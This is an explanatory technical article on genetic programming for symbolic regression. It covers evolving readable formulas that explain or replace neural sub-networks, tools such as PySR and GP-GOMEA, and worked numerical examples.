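# Genetic programming for symbolic expressions that replace neural sub-networks and serve as interpretable models

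## Formulas, neural networks and three ways to use one for the other

Genetic programming is a search method that keeps a population of computer programs, scores each one on a task, and builds new programs by altering and recombining the better ones. When the programs are mathematical formulas and the task is to match a set of data, the method produces models that a person can read, unlike neural networks, the numerical models behind most current artificial intelligence. An evolved formula can describe what a network does, replace one of its parts, or be used instead of the network.

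### A network as a chain of functions

A neural network takes a list of numbers x and returns another list. It works in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function σ, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero:

h = σ(Wx + b)

The next layer takes h as its input, so a network with three layers computes f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), a composition of functions. Training adjusts the weights and offsets until the outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. Even a toy network with three inputs, one layer of 64 units and a single output has 321 weights and offsets. Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva (2020), in *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models*, treat deep networks as black boxes because a composition of many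 nonlinear functions is hard to interpret, even when every number in it is visible.

A sub-network is one of these functions, or a group of them, with defined inputs and outputs. It may be a single layer, a block of layers, or a branch that handles one kind of data. Its inputs need not be the inputs of the whole network; f₂ above takes the output of f₁, not x. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026), a software package for fitting formulas to network parts, requires only that the part map each list of input numbers to a list of output numbers. The software records both lists while the network runs on sample data, then fits a separate formula to each output, so a layer with 64 outputs needs 64 formulas. Parts with few inputs and outputs are much better targets.

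### A formula as a tree

A symbolic expression is a closed-form formula made of input variables, constants and a fixed set of operators. Ferreira and colleagues give x₀² + 0.5·x₂ − 3 as an example. It uses two inputs, ignores any x₁ that the data may contain, and has two constants. As an expression tree, with the square written out as a multiplication, it looks like this:

```
            −
          /   \
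         +     3
       /   \
      ×     ×
     / \   / \
   x₀  x₀ 0.5 x₂
```

The inner nodes hold operators, and the leaves hold variables and constants. The formula is evaluated from the bottom up. With x₀ = 2 and x₂ = 4, the two products are 4 and 2, their sum is 6, and subtracting 3 gives 3. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) calls the leaves terminals and the operators functions. Together they make up the primitive set, which the user chooses before the search begins.

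The size of a tree is its number of nodes. This tree has four operators and five leaves, so its size is nine. The count depends on which operators are available. With a squaring operator, which has one branch instead of two, the same formula has eight nodes.

Tools also measure size differently, so two formulas reported as size 15 in different papers may be quite different. PySR, a widely used open-source program, counts every node as one by default, but Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, lets users change the weights, because an operator that looks ordinary to a particle physicist may look strange to someone who studies fluids. Tan and colleagues' default settings count a sine or an exponential as three. To compare tools fairly, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, converted every tool's output to a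 common format and then counted nodes. They simplified the formulas very little, since automatic simplification can make a formula longer.

### Why the form is harder than the constants

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits data when nobody has fixed its form or its constants in advance. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, state it as an optimization problem. The user supplies a primitive set, n data points (xᵢ, yᵢ), and a loss L that measures the distance between the predictions and the targets. The primitive set determines a search space F, which contains every function that one can build by composing its members. The task is to find

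f* = argmin L(y, f(x)), over all f in F,

that is, the function in F with the smallest loss.

Ordinary regression is a much smaller problem because a person picks the form of the formula first. If the form is a·x₀² + b·x₂ + c, only the three constants are unknown, and least squares finds them by solving a small system of linear equations. Even when the constants sit inside a sine or an exponential, the loss usually changes smoothly with them, so an algorithm can follow the slope downhill. A search over forms has no slope to follow, because nothing lies halfway between a plus sign and a multiplication sign, and changing one operator near the top of the tree can ruin a good formula.

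The number of candidates is also enormous. With the four arithmetic operators, and one of three variables or a constant at each leaf, there are about 3.7 million different trees with nine nodes and about 1.3 quadrillion with nineteen, although many are algebraically equivalent. Cranmer points out that without constants, the formulas up to a given size form a finite list, which a computer can sometimes search by brute force, but arbitrary real constants make the set uncountably infinite. A formula with the right form but the wrong constants scores badly, so the search may discard it. Most of the best-performing tools in Aldeia and colleagues' benchmark tune constants as part of the search.

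Virgolin and Pissis proved that symbolic regression is NP-hard, so the difficulty is not just a failing of current algorithms. No algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof starts from a known hard problem: given some whole-number weights and a target t, decide whether some of the weights, each used as often as needed, add up to exactly t. The proof treats the weights as the input variables of a single data point and t as its target value, and allows addition as the only operator. A formula with zero error then exists exactly when the weights can add up to t, so a fast method for symbolic regression would also solve the weights problem fast. Symbolic regression remains NP-hard with free constants, because a second data point with zeros for all its inputs and its target forces the constant term to be zero.

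This result concerns worst cases and guaranteed optima, so a search can still find a good short formula on ordinary data, and often does. The result explains why practical tools rely on heuristics such as genetic programming, without proving that the formula they find is the best one.

### Explaining, replacing, or doing without

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to estimate a patient's risk from measurements, and someone gives the doctors a formula. What the doctors can conclude from it depends on how the formula relates to the network.

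The formula may explain a network that stays in use. GPX, a method from Ferreira and colleagues, generates artificial data points close to one case, gets the network's prediction for each, and evolves a formula that reproduces those predictions. The doctors would learn roughly how the estimate moves when this patient's measurements change a little. They would not learn what the network computes, and wherever the formula and the network disagree, the network's answer is still the one used for the patient. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, warn that such after-the-fact approximations can distort the original model's logic, and they describe a growing consensus in favor of models that are readable from the start.

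To replace a sub-network, engineers record its inputs and outputs, fit a formula to them, and put the formula in the sub-network's place. The result is a hybrid model, partly neural and partly symbolic. The formula describes exactly what that part of the deployed system does, because the system runs the formula itself. This remains true even if the formula matches the old sub-network poorly, but the system then behaves differently from the one the engineers trained.

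When a formula replaces only part of a network, however, the reader can understand only that part. A doctor can judge whether a formula makes sense if its inputs are age and blood pressure, but if it sits between two neural layers, an input such as x₂ is a number that an earlier layer produced. The term "0.5·x₂" is then exact but tells the doctor very little. Replacing all of a network's learned functions with formulas removes this limit. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) does this and obtains a model with no neural parts.

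The hospital could also skip the network and run symbolic regression on its patient records. The formula would then be the whole model (a white-box model), and the doctors could recompute any estimate by hand, provided the formula is short enough to follow, which would have to be tested with readers. But they still would not know whether the formula is right about patients. In one of Aldeia and colleagues' test problems, for example, the tools were supposed to recover Kepler's third law from his data on six planets. Under that law, the period of an orbit keeps growing with its radius. The closest formula they found was 1.98·tanh(0.66·a − 0.56) + 0.78, in standardized units. It has ten nodes, anyone can check it, and its fit is perfect to two decimals. But the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, levels off for large inputs, so the formula would be badly wrong for a planet far enough out.

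### Scores

For numerical predictions, the basic score is the mean squared error, the average of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² over the data points, where yᵢ is the true value and ŷᵢ the prediction. Its value depends on the units of measurement. The coefficient of determination, R², removes that dependence by comparing the model with one that always predicts the average ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average, and negative for a worse one. A formula with a lower R² can still be the better one. In the same benchmark, the formula closest to Hubble's law on the recession of galaxies has three nodes and an R² of 0.86, because the original measurements are noisy. Aldeia and colleagues caution that a longer formula with a higher R² on such data has often fitted the noise. It also matters which run a paper reports, since genetic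 programming is random and two runs rarely end with the same formula. Aldeia and colleagues ran each tool 30 times on each dataset and based their main comparison on the best run, which they call an optimistic view.

Plain accuracy can be misleading when a model sorts cases into classes. If 90 of 100 patients are healthy, a model that calls everyone healthy is right 90% of the time but useless. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers in each class. This model scores 100% on the healthy patients and 0% on the ill ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin would give on average.

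Fidelity is calculated in the same way as these scores, but it compares a formula with the output of the network or sub-network it imitates instead of with the true answer. Ferreira and colleagues use the average squared difference for numbers and, for classes, the share of points at which the formula and the black box agree. High fidelity does not determine how accurate the formula is. For example, if a network is right in 80% of cases with two possible answers and a formula agrees with it in 90%, the formula's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 70% if the two disagree only where the network is right, and 90% if they disagree only where the network is wrong.

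A formula can improve on a network by departing from it. Tan and colleagues trained a network on one path of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and replaced its central part with formulas. The original network predicted best on the training path, but the version with formulas had a much lower average error over 200 new paths. This suggests that the network had learned peculiarities of its training path, which a formula with perfect fidelity would have copied. When a formula replaces only part of a network, the later layers may shrink or magnify any error it introduces, so a fidelity score for that part is of little use without the task accuracy of the whole model after the swap.

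### From Koza to current tools

Programs that look for equations are older than genetic programming. Cranmer traces them to the 1970s and 1980s and to BACON, which used rules of thumb to recover simple physical laws from idealized data. The computer scientist John Koza popularized the evolutionary approach with his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*, and regression was only one of his uses for it. *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection* (Koza, 1994) illustrates the method by recovering an economic equation from noisy data and by evolving a program to back up a tractor-trailer truck.

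The next landmark was *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009), from Cornell University. Schmidt and Lipson filmed oscillators and pendulums, gave the motion data to an evolutionary search, and obtained equations for the conservation of energy. The hardest case, a double pendulum, took about 30 hours on 32 processor cores. They publicly released their software, Eureqa, the same year.

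They wrote that the search used no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed this in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They proved that the scoring rule, as published for systems with more than two variables, gives every candidate formula the same score. They argued that the results probably came from an altered rule, which has Hamilton's equations or Newton's second law built into it. If so, the scientists supplied more of the physics than they said. Hillar and Sommer still accept that the search can find energy laws with the altered rule.

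In 2020 Cranmer and colleagues joined the two lines of work by applying Eureqa to the inside of a trained graph network, which passes messages between interacting objects. Eureqa is now a closed commercial product that scientists seldom use. PySR, first released in 2020, has taken over much of its role, and Tan and colleagues' SymTorch connects PySR to PyTorch, a common library for building neural networks.

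Genetic programming now has competitors, including neural networks trained to output formulas directly. More than half of the 25 tools in Aldeia and colleagues' benchmark still use genetic programming in some form, though no tool performed best on every dataset. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes it as central to the field and says many researchers consider Operon, which tunes constants during the evolutionary search, the strongest tool. *A-SR* (2026), one of the newest tools, uses a hierarchy of agents built on large language models to run the search.

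## How genetic programming evolves a formula

Genetic programming starts with random formulas, then repeats a cycle of scoring, selection, variation and replacement until a formula is good enough or time runs out.

### Operators, first trees and scores

The user's choice of operators limits which formulas the search can find. Poli and colleagues point out that the four arithmetic operations can only approximate an exponential, however long the search runs. They add that a few unnecessary operators do not usually slow the search much.

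Every operator must also accept any number another operator returns, because the search combines them freely. Division fails when the divisor is zero, so x/(x − 2) has no value at x = 2. Many programs therefore use "protected" division, which returns 1 when the divisor is zero. This prevents crashes, but the printed formula is then not quite the one the computer evaluates. *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling* (Keijzer, 2003) proposes a safer method, which uses interval arithmetic to calculate the range of values each subtree can take, so that the program can reject a formula that might divide by zero.

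Most programs create the first trees using Koza's method. Half of the trees have all their leaves at the same depth, and the other half have branches that may stop early, which gives a variety of shapes. A tree's depth is the number of steps from its top to its lowest leaf, and the limits for the first trees usually range from 2 to 6.

The program then runs every formula on the data and computes its fitness, the score that affects its chance of becoming a parent. This step takes most of the running time. Running 500 formulas of 20 nodes each on 1,000 data points, for 50 generations, requires about 500 million node evaluations.

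### One generation by hand

Suppose the data are five points, with x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and y = 1, 3, 9, 19, 33. They follow y = 2x² + 1, but the program is given only the points. This example uses a population of four formulas, though real populations usually have at least 500.

| | Formula | Size | Predictions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x·(x + 3) | 5 | 0, 4, 10, 18, 28 | 5.8 |
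| B | (x + x) + 1 | 5 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 147.2 |
| C | x·x | 3 | 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 | 83.8 |
| D | 5 − x | 3 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 273.2 |

The most common way to choose parents is tournament selection. The program draws a few formulas at random, and the best of them becomes a parent. If the draws here are A against C and B against D, the parents are A and B, even though C has a smaller error than B. Poli and colleagues see two advantages in this method. Mediocre formulas keep some chance of becoming parents, and one outstanding formula cannot fill the next generation with its children, because how much better it is than the others doesn't affect its chance of selection.

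Subtree crossover then picks a random node in each parent and puts a copy of the second parent's subtree in place of the first parent's. Here it replaces (x + 3) in A with (x + x) from B:

```
    A                B               child

    ×                +                 ×
   / \              / \               / \
  x   +            +   1             x   +
     / \          / \                   / \
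    x   3        x   x                 x   x
```

The child, x·(x + x), equals 2x². Each of its predictions is too low by exactly 1, so its error is 1.0, much lower than either parent's. Some other cuts make the error worse. For example, if crossover replaces the 3 in A with the whole of C, the result is x·(x + x·x), with an error of 501.8.

Mutation changes a single formula. Subtree mutation replaces a random subtree with a newly generated one, and point mutation swaps one node for another with the same number of branches. Turning the plus sign in A into a minus sign gives x·(x − 3), with an error of 269.8.

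Suppose the next generation consists of these three new formulas and an unchanged copy of A. The lowest error falls from 5.8 to 1.0, but the average error rises from 127.5 to 194.6. Most random changes make a formula worse, and the method makes progress only because selection repeatedly picks the few that help.

Traditionally, crossover produces about 90% of the children and mutation about 1%, although Poli and colleagues report that an even mix also works well. Both operators ignore what the subtrees do. *Improving Model-Based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions* (Virgolin, Alderliesten and colleagues, 2021) describes GP-GOMEA, which instead learns which tree positions depend on each other. The run stops when the error falls below a threshold or after a fixed number of generations, often between ten and fifty, and the program returns the best formula it has found.

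### Finding the constants

In the oldest approach, the program draws a random number from a range such as −5 to 5 whenever it creates a constant leaf, and that number stays fixed. The search can build other constants by arithmetic, such as 6 from 3 + 3, but reaching a value like 24.3 this way is slow.

Linear scaling gets two of the constants by calculation. Before computing a formula's error, the program multiplies the formula's output f by a slope b and adds an intercept a, chosen by least squares:

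b = Σ(fᵢ − f̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²

a = ȳ − b·f̄

For formula C, x·x, the average output f̄ is 6 and the average target ȳ is 13. The two sums are 348 and 174, so b = 348/174 = 2 and a = 13 − 2·6 = 1. The scaled formula, 2·(x·x) + 1, is the exact answer, so C's error drops from 83.8 to zero, while A's drops only from 5.8 to 2.0. With scaling, C would have won the tournament it lost to A, and the run would have ended. B and D, both straight lines, now tie at 11.2 because the scaled error in effect depends only on a formula's shape, not on its height or stretch.

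*GPTIPS 2* (2014), which describes a MATLAB package, points out that scaling can never make the fit to the training data worse, because setting b = 1 and a = 0 gives the raw output. In *Scaled Symbolic Regression*, Keijzer argues that the scaled error should become the standard error measure because it adds no settings for the user to choose. Scaling adds up to four nodes to the final formula, and a fair count of the formula's size should include them.

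Scaling cannot set constants inside a formula, so in 213.81·(1 − e^(−0.547x)) it can set the 213.81 but not the 0.547. These inner constants can greatly change a formula's shape. *TSGP-2* (2026) uses the example of (0.2x + 0.5)², which is almost a straight line over typical inputs. If x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a straight line explains about 93% of the variation in that formula, but only 11% of the variation in (2x + 0.5)².

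Many tools therefore tune the constants of each candidate numerically. BFGS, a common method, estimates the curvature of the error from its slopes, then steps toward a minimum. The Levenberg–Marquardt method, designed for squared errors, starts with small downhill steps and switches to larger least-squares steps as the fit improves.

dos Reis, Caminha and Penna (2024), in *Benchmarking symbolic regression constant optimization schemes*, tested seven such methods, and a control without tuning, inside a deliberately plain genetic program. The ten target formulas each had one variable. Without tuning, the search did not converge on any of them, not even on the straight line 1.57 + 24.3x. On easy problems every tuning method worked. Levenberg–Marquardt tended to reach the smallest errors, and two methods that do not use slopes, dual annealing and differential evolution, did consistently worse,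 but no method was best on every problem.

### Bloat

Poli and colleagues define bloat as the uncontrolled growth of programs during a run. For example, x·x + (x − x)·(x + 3) has eleven nodes and makes the same predictions as x·x, which has three, so both get the same score if it is based only on error. One explanation for bloat is that such padding makes crossover less likely to harm a formula. Replacing (x + 3) changes no predictions, because the program multiplies whatever goes there by zero, so padded formulas pass on their accuracy more reliably than short ones. Extra nodes can also lower the error by fitting noise in the data.

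*GESR* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much larger than necessary evolved formulas can be. It compares formula sizes on problems where every tool reached an R² above 0.999. On the problems from the Nguyen set, a group of short test formulas, gplearn, a fairly plain genetic programming library, produced formulas averaging 37.4 nodes, compared with 17.3 for PySR.

The simplest remedy is a limit on depth or size, with the program discarding any child that exceeds it. A limit does not favor shorter formulas among those it allows. A size penalty does, by ranking formulas on

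error + c · size

where the user chooses c. The choice is awkward, because c has to suit the units of the error. In the example above, with raw errors, any c over 39 would rank x·x ahead of formula A, although its error is 14 times as large. With a c close to zero, the penalty does little more than break ties.

### The PySR algorithm

Cranmer describes in detail the algorithm of PySR, which SymTorch and much other current work rely on. By default, PySR runs 40 populations of 1,000 formulas. Each formula starts with three nodes, for example 3.2 + x₁. PySR then repeatedly evolves, simplifies and optimizes each population.

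During the evolving stage, a population of formulas undergoes 300,000 rounds of variation. Tournaments of 12 formulas select which ones to vary. The best formula in a tournament wins with a probability of 90%; otherwise it drops out and the next best gets the same chance. Only 1% of the rounds use crossover and the rest use mutation, nearly the reverse of the traditional rates. A mutation can rescale a constant, swap an operator, add or delete nodes, or replace the whole formula with a random tree. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population instead of the worst, which makes it harder for an early success to take over.

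PySR also accepts some harmful mutations, a technique called simulated annealing. Leaving aside an adjustment for size, it keeps a mutation that raises the loss by Δ with probability

exp(−Δ / (0.1·T))

where the "temperature" T falls from 1 to 0 during the stage. A mutation with Δ = 0.1 has a 37% chance of survival at the start. When T has dropped to 0.1, the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

Next, PySR simplifies each formula with algebraic rules and tunes its constants, by default with BFGS. It does not simplify after every mutation, because redundant formulas sometimes mutate into useful ones. For example, one more mutation could turn x·x − x·x into x·x − x·y, but simplifying first would reduce it to 0.

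PySR keeps a record of the most accurate formula found at each size. After each loop, a step called migration gives every formula a 5% chance of being replaced by one from this record, and another 5% chance of being replaced by one of the best from the other populations. At the end, PySR gives the user the record and a rule for choosing one formula from it.

To guard against bloat, PySR uses an adaptive penalty. It multiplies a formula's loss by a factor that grows with the number of formulas of the same size in recent generations. If formulas with 15 nodes are common, they all become less competitive, and the search spreads to shorter and longer ones.

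Cranmer tested PySR and five other tools on nine laws that scientists originally found from data, using the historical measurements where he could get them and noisy simulated data otherwise. Each tool had five one-hour runs per law on eight processor cores. PySR found seven of the laws in all five runs, but never found Planck's law or the Rydberg formula. It succeeded in 35 of its 45 runs, compared with 22 for the runner-up, DSR, and 9 for Operon. DSR trains a neural network to write formulas. Cranmer, who wrote PySR, warns that he was more likely to run his own tool in a stable setup. DSR's results support this warning, since 17 of its 23 unsuccessful runs produced no usable formula.

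### Cartesian genetic programming

A tree has to repeat any intermediate result that it uses twice. Cartesian genetic programming avoids this by storing a formula as a list of numbered nodes, each of which can use the result of any earlier node. The name comes from the original layout of the nodes in a two-dimensional grid; modern versions usually put them in a single row. Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming on Max*, use an example like this one:

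```
node 0:   x₀
node 1:   x₁
node 2:   node 0 + node 0
node 3:   node 2 × node 1
node 4:   node 3 − node 2
node 5:   node 1 + node 3     (unused)
output:   node 4
```

The output is (x₀ + x₀)·x₁ − (x₀ + x₀). As a tree, this formula has nine nodes and contains x₀ + x₀ twice. Here, node 2 computes the sum once, and nodes 3 and 4 both use it. The computer stores each node that performs a calculation as a few whole numbers, one for the operator and the others for its inputs, so a mutation just changes a number.

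Node 5 is inactive because no path leads from it to the output, so the program skips it when evaluating the formula. Mutations can alter it for many generations without affecting the score. If a later mutation connects the output to node 5 instead of node 4, all those changes take effect at once. This neutral drift may help the search, according to *Analysing the Influence of Reorder Strategies for Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2024). To exploit this drift, the usual algorithm keeps one parent, makes about four mutated children, and lets a child replace the parent even when their scores are equal. SRNet, a system that finds formulas for the layers of a trained network, builds on this representation.

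Dang and colleagues proved that reusing intermediate results can make the search exponentially faster on a test problem called Max. The task is to build the largest possible number from one constant, using only addition and multiplication, within a depth limit D. The best tree has n = 2^(D+1) − 1 nodes, or 2,047 for a depth of 10. All the subtrees at each level are identical, so a Cartesian program needs only ten calculating nodes for that depth. A simple tree-based search takes on the order of n·log n evaluations to find the best tree, while the Cartesian search takes at most on the order of (log n)⁹.

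However, the guarantee matters only for gigantic trees. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, the Cartesian search's upper limit of (log n)⁹ is about 2.4 billion for n = 2,047, compared with about 22,500 for the tree search. It becomes the smaller of the two only beyond roughly ten trillion nodes. The actual Cartesian search may be much faster than this limit. Max is also an ideal case for reuse, and most scientific formulas contain much less repetition.

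### Neural networks and language models as guides

Much of the work from 2026 aims to make variation less random. Li and colleagues' GESR uses two BERT-type neural networks, which predict missing words in a text. GESR writes a formula as a sequence of symbols and hides one of them. The first network takes this sequence and the data, and fills the gap with the symbol it rates most probable. The second network takes two parent formulas and chooses where to cut them for crossover.

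To train the first network, Li and colleagues needed many examples of changes that improve a formula. Ordinary formulas have no intermediate steps between operators, so they replaced an operator with a weighted mixture, such as 0.7·(u + v) + 0.3·(u·v), tuned the weights with BFGS, and rounded the mixture to a single symbol. The training examples for crossover came from recorded runs.

Averaged over the published results for 13 sets of problems, replacing random variation with guided variation in GESR raised R² from 0.951 to 0.992, reduced formula size from 38.7 to 19.4 nodes, and cut running time from 169 to 117 seconds. But on the one set of real data without known formulas, the unguided program had the higher R², 0.952 against 0.936. GESR's gain over PySR was also much smaller, since PySR averaged an R² of 0.988 with 26.9 nodes. GESR doesn't work on datasets with more than ten variables,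 the most its networks saw in training.

Large language models can also write formulas themselves. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) points out that each call to a language model takes a lot of compute, whereas classical operators are uninformed but take almost none, so a run can apply them millions of times.

*EvoMO-SR* (Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues, 2026) generates only 1,000 formulas per run. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, receives a description of the problem, including what the variables mean, and writes a formula with blanks for the constants, which a numerical optimizer then fills in. In later generations, the prompt contains an existing formula, its score, and an instruction either to refine it or to propose something completely different. Half the time, the prompt also includes a term from an earlier formula that fitted well. EvoMO-SR selects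 survivors for low error and small size.

Rossetti and colleagues compared it with two earlier systems that use language models. LLM-SR also has the language model write whole formulas. LaSR adds a language model to PySR, where it carries out some of the mutations and crossovers and summarizes good formulas as ideas in plain words. The 129 test problems come from known scientific equations with invented terms added, so that a language model cannot just recall the answer. The table gives the errors on data beyond the range used for fitting, for example at later times. The error is 1 − R², so always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

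| Method | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 0.23 | 181 | 367 | 26 |
| Operon | 0.15 | 7.5 | 49 | 1.1 |
| GP-GOMEA | 0.041 | 2.6 | 24 | 0.12 |
| LaSR | 0.039 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.035 |
| LLM-SR | 0.00077 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.0067 |
| EvoMO-SR | 0.000055 | 0.0063 | 0.014 | 0.0000027 |

EvoMO-SR also had the lowest error within the fitted range in every field except physics, where LLM-SR was slightly ahead. The table does not compare search methods alone, because the language models could use the meaning of the variables and the classical tools cannot. Comparing LaSR with PySR comes closest to testing what a language model adds, and LaSR had the lower error in all eight comparisons. Operon also beat PySR in all eight, which is surprising because PySR beat Operon in Cranmer's benchmark. However, Cranmer counted recovered laws, while Rossetti and colleagues measured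 prediction errors.

A system could have low errors without finding the right equation. Rossetti and colleagues also measured how much the subtrees of each result overlapped with those of the true formula, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every method, most scores fell between roughly 0.15 and 0.4, and on the physics problems GP-GOMEA had the highest average. In a separate test with four randomly generated formulas, EvoMO-SR typically recovered every term of the simplest, 1.88·sin x₁ + 1.61·cos x₀. On the two longest, its typical scores for matching terms were only 0.18 and 0.40, though its predictions were still very accurate.

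## GP-GOMEA and the search for small formulas

Subtree crossover cuts formulas at random points, so it often breaks up groups of nodes that work well together. GP-GOMEA, the genetic programming version of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm, looks for such groups in the population and copies each one as a unit. Virgolin and colleagues use it to find accurate formulas under a strict size limit, because several methods known for their accuracy produce unreadable formulas with hundreds of nodes, and in extreme cases billions. On SRBench, a large public benchmark for symbolic regression, GP-GOMEA is among the tools with the best balance of accuracy and size.

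### A fixed template

In ordinary genetic programming every tree has its own shape, so "the third node" means something different in each one. GP-GOMEA gives all trees the same shape, which makes it possible to compare positions across the population. Every node above the bottom level has exactly r children, where r is the largest number of inputs that any operator takes. All branches reach the same height h, which the user chooses. The number of nodes is therefore

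ℓ = 1 + r + r² + … + r^h = (r^(h+1) − 1) / (r − 1)

With two inputs per operator, a height of 4 gives ℓ = (2⁵ − 1)/(2 − 1) = 31 nodes. A height of 3 gives 15 nodes and a height of 5 gives 63. Virgolin and colleagues recommend a height of at most 4, based on how readable they themselves found the resulting formulas. They could mostly follow formulas with 15 nodes, sometimes struggled with 31, and found those with 63 too long to attempt.

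Most formulas do not fill the template. The formula x·(x + 3), which was formula A in the example worked by hand, has five nodes, while a template of height 2 has seven:

```
                 0: ×
              /        \
          1: x          4: +
         /    \        /    \
     [2: 5]  [3: x]  5: x   6: 3
```

The brackets mark inactive nodes, or introns. The variable at position 1 takes no inputs, so the two nodes below it have no effect on the output. An operator with one input, such as a sine, uses only its left child. Inactive nodes can become active if a node above them changes. For example, changing position 1 to a plus sign would make the formula (5 + x)·(x + 3).

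The template limits the shape of a formula as well as its size. For example, 1 + x·(1 + x·(1 + x)) has only eleven nodes, but its tree has height five, one more than the 31-node template allows, so it does not fit unless it is rearranged.

### Learning which positions belong together

Linkage is the statistical dependence between two positions in the trees of a population. GP-GOMEA measures it by mutual information:

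MI(i, j) = H(i) + H(j) − H(i, j)

Here H(i) is the entropy of position i, which measures how varied its symbols are. It equals −Σ p·log₂ p, summed over all symbols, where p is the share of trees with a given symbol at that position. H(i, j) is the entropy of the pair of symbols at positions i and j. If the two positions vary independently, H(i, j) equals H(i) + H(j) and the mutual information is zero. The mutual information is higher when the symbol at one position is more informative about the symbol at the other.

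Koch, Alderliesten and Bosman (2026), in *Introns and Templates Matter*, give an example small enough to check by hand, with four trees in a template of height 1:

| Formula | Position 0 (root) | Position 1 (left) | Position 2 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x₀ | sin | x₀ | x₁ (inactive) |
| x₀ | x₀ | x₁ (inactive) | x₀ (inactive) |
| sin x₁ | sin | x₁ | x₀ (inactive) |
| x₀ + x₁ | + | x₀ | x₁ |

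Position 1 holds x₀ in half of the trees and x₁ in the other half, so its entropy is 1 bit. The same is true of position 2. Together, the two positions hold either (x₀, x₁) or (x₁, x₀), each in two trees, so their joint entropy is also 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, the highest value possible here, because each position determines the other.

The root holds a sine in half of the trees and two other symbols in a quarter each, so its entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. The root and position 1 form four equally common pairs, so their joint entropy is 2 bits. Their mutual information is therefore 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5 bits, and it is the same for the root and position 2.

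Next, GP-GOMEA groups the positions. It starts with each position on its own, merges the two groups with the highest mutual information, and repeats this until a single group remains. For groups of several positions, it uses the average mutual information over all pairs. In the example, positions 1 and 2 merge first, and then the root joins them. These merges form a linkage tree, in which each group is a set of positions that GP-GOMEA will later copy together. It leaves out the last group, which contains every position, because copying it would replace the whole formula. The example therefore gives the sets {0}, {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. A template with ℓ nodes always gives 2ℓ − 2 sets, or 60 for the 31-node template. GP-GOMEA builds a new linkage tree in every generation.

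One problem is that a brand-new population already shows dependence between positions. When the program creates the first trees, it places an operator at position 1 only if the root is an operator too. The two positions then have positive mutual information, although selection has not yet favored any combination. Virgolin and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each entropy by a factor:

MI′(i, j) = βᵢ·H(i) + βⱼ·H(j) − βᵢⱼ·H(i, j)

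with βᵢ = 1/H₁(i) and βᵢⱼ = 2/H₁(i, j), where H₁ is the entropy in the first generation. In that generation each single term equals 1 and the joint term equals 2, so the corrected value is always zero. If the four trees above were the first generation, the joint factor for positions 1 and 2 would be 2/1 = 2, and their linkage would fall from 1 to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Only dependence that appears later counts. The correction needs a large population, since the factors come from a random sample. With ten trees, corrected values in the second generation of one run ranged from −0.79 to 1.03, when most of them should have been close to zero.

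Random constants cause a different problem because two draws rarely give the same number. Nearly every constant would count as its own symbol, and no pattern could show up. GP-GOMEA gives the first 100 distinct constants their own symbols and treats each later one as the nearest of these. On six of ten datasets, this grouping led to significantly lower training errors than keeping all constants separate. It also made runs much faster, with a typical run on the smallest dataset taking 25 seconds instead of 237.

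### Optimal mixing

The linked sets then guide a variation step called gene-pool optimal mixing. For each formula in the population, the program makes a copy and goes through the sets in random order. For each set, it picks a random donor from the population and replaces the copy's nodes at those positions with the donor's. It keeps the change if the error is no worse than before and otherwise undoes it.

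Take x·(x + 3) in the template above, with the data from the earlier example, y = 2x² + 1 for x = 0 to 4. Its mean squared error, without linear scaling, is 5.8. Three steps could go like this:

| Linked set | Nodes from the donor | Resulting formula | Error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {6} | x | x·(x + x) | 1.0 | keep |
| {0, 1} | + and 1 | 1 + (x + x) | 147.2 | undo |
| {2, 3} | x and 2 | x·(x + x) | not computed | keep |

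The last step changes only inactive nodes, so the output stays the same and the program skips the calculation. Keeping changes that make no difference allows neutral drift, as in Cartesian genetic programming.

GP-GOMEA does not need tournaments because each step already includes selection. A formula's error never rises from one generation to the next when measured on the same data, whereas one generation of crossover and mutation raised the average error in the earlier example. Optimal mixing can also copy nodes from separate branches at the same time, which subtree crossover cannot do.

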